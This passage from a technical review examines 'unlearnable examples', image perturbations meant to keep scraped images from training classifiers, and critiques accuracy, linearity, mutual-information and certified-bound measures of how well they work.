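A victim model's test accuracy is a lower limit on what the best training recipe could achieve with the same images. Even a hundred failed recipes don't prove that every recipe would fail, because an untried one could succeed.

Some attacks don't even require a countermeasure. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on perturbed CIFAR-10 images: LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, and fully connected networks with two and three layers. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

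| Network | Clean set | AR | Transferable Unlearnable Examples | REM | NTGA | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.45 | 17.41 | 11.25 | 22.94 | 23.11 | 9.95 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 73.33 | 28.37 | 29.97 | 44.06 | 10.80 |
| Three-layer | 62.12 | 62.02 | 56.55 | 48.61 | 44.81 | 14.16 |
| Two-layer | 56.15 | 56.75 | 48.75 | 47.37 | 39.34 | 17.82 |

AR doesn't harm the two fully connected networks at all, probably because they have no sliding filters to pick up its rule. On the same AR images, the two-layer network reaches 57% accuracy and the ResNet18 reaches 17%. A scraper who tried only modern networks might therefore give up on images that a very simple network can learn from.

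MI-UE, Zhu and colleagues' own attack, works on all four networks but not against every training recipe. Compressing the images raised test accuracy under MI-UE from 9.95% to 81.35%, compared with 82.71% for the matched clean control. With AVATAR, which reconstructs the images using a diffusion model, accuracy was 86.18%, compared with 89.15% for its control. Zhu and colleagues found that four of the countermeasures they tested brought accuracy above 80% for all eight attacks in the comparison, and they write that this vulnerability may be an intrinsic drawback of unlearnable examples.

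An owner also must choose a perturbation before knowing what a scraper will try. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stress that published images can't be changed afterwards and must withstand future methods as well as current ones. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues covers several kinds of image protection and finds that researchers still test most of them mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

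### Measuring how the network has changed

Because accuracy says so little about what a network has learned, several groups have proposed measuring something else alongside it.

Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on partly altered sets are fragile, and they use this fragility to measure how linear the networks have become. Shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss especially damages a linear function, because the effects add up, so Liu and colleagues treat the extra loss of accuracy as a sign of linearity. With half the training images altered, shifts of 1/255 caused an extra loss of 9.6 to 25.4 points, depending on the attack. The researchers conclude that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave like linear ones, which can't learn complex features.

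The measurement assumes that fragility comes from linearity, but a network can be fragile for other reasons. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' finding that truly linear classifiers trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images get more than 30% of clean test images right. If a ResNet18 gets 10% on the same images, being limited to a linear function can't be the whole reason.

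Liu and colleagues also compared the loss gradients of different clean images from the same class. The average cosine between them was 0.10 to 0.20 in a network trained on clean data and 0.27 to 0.73 in networks trained on perturbed data, with AR highest overall. They interpret the higher values as a loss of diversity in what the network learns, but the values may partly reflect the low accuracy itself. If a network confidently classifies every cat as a frog, correcting any of these mistakes requires much the same change to the weights, so the gradients will be similar.

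*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* uses an unlearnable distance, which compares how many weights can still learn usefully on the perturbed set and on the clean set. This measure includes a clean control, but it too describes one architecture at a time, and the results for small networks show how much the architecture can matter.

### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between the features that a victim model computes for a clean image and those it computes for the perturbed copy. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. The two sets of features should be closely related if the model has learned about objects, because both images show the same object, and less related if it has learned about perturbations.

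Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto single lines and estimate it there, mainly with histograms. On CIFAR-10, they got 0.71 for a network trained on clean images and 0.67 for one trained with a different random pattern on each image. Such random patterns hardly affect accuracy. For nine effective attacks, the values ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend.

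The rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy is 0.78. This figure includes random noise, which is ineffective, at one end and MI-UE, which Zhu and colleagues designed to reduce mutual information, at the other. Without those two, the correlation is 0.57, which is too weak to rule out chance with only eight attacks. AR, for example, has the second-lowest mutual information but is only moderately effective at lowering accuracy.

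An experiment that changed mutual information deliberately is better evidence. With a penalty on mutual information added to the error-minimising attack, the estimate fell from 0.64 to 0.53 and accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. The penalty may have changed the perturbations in other ways too, but the result is at least what the theory predicts.

The theory itself is weaker than it looks. Under several assumptions, including that the features within each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, Zhu and colleagues prove that

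> clean error ≤ perturbed error − 4I + 4H + D/2

Here I is the mutual information, H is the uncertainty about the label and D measures how different the two distributions of features are. Reducing I raises the upper limit on the clean error but doesn't force the error itself to rise. For ten balanced classes, 4H is about 9.2, and an error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit constrains the error only if I is above about 2. The published estimates are far lower, though they come from single lines and aren't directly comparable with I.

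The measure also shares the main weakness of test accuracy, because its features come from one trained network. MI-UE has the lowest mutual information of all the attacks, but compression removes nearly all of its effect.

### A certified upper limit

Ideally, a data owner would have an upper limit on the accuracy that any scraper could reach. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, offer a limited version of this, called certified learnability. They train a surrogate model on the perturbed images, make 1,000 copies of it, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy. They measure each copy's accuracy on clean test images.

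The certificate covers networks whose weights come from the same kind of noise around a slightly different centre, at most a distance η from the surrogate's weights in the L2 norm. To allow for the shift, Wang, Xue and colleagues read off a higher percentile of the 1,000 accuracies than the one they want to guarantee:

> percentile to read = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and q is the probability with which the limit should hold. For q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, the formula gives 99.4%. After a further correction for using only 1,000 copies, the limit is close to the highest accuracy among them. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 13.43% for the paper's own attack, PUE, 13.65% for OPS and 14.33% for a class-wise error-minimising attack.

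These limits apply to very few networks that anyone would train. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 moves a copy about 0.8 × √11,000,000, or 2,650, from its centre. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained ten networks on PUE images with different seeds and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts two such networks about 33 apart. That is much more than the permitted shift of 1, but much less than the distance to a typical noisy copy. They argue that the certificate can still cover networks from different runs because each weight lies well within the range of the noise. Each weight does, but noise this strong would practically never leave all 11 million weights so close to the centre at once.

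In their recovery experiment, they took networks trained in the ordinary way on perturbed images and fine-tuned them on 20% of the clean training images, while limiting how far the weights could move. Accuracy rose to 72.37% for PUE and 78.55% for the error-minimising attack, and most of the recovery was possible within a distance of 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the accuracy of noisy copies around a shifted centre, not the accuracy of the network at the centre. It also doesn't show that the perturbed images were useful, since a network can reach similar accuracy from a smaller number of clean images alone. But an owner would be badly mistaken to treat 13.43% as the highest accuracy a scraper could achieve.

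Wang, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that confident certificates are possible only for small η, and that their certified limit may be well below the best accuracy a scraper could reach. For OPS, the certified limit is 13.65%, which is at least 74 points too low, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.94% on OPS images with orthogonal projection and no clean training images.
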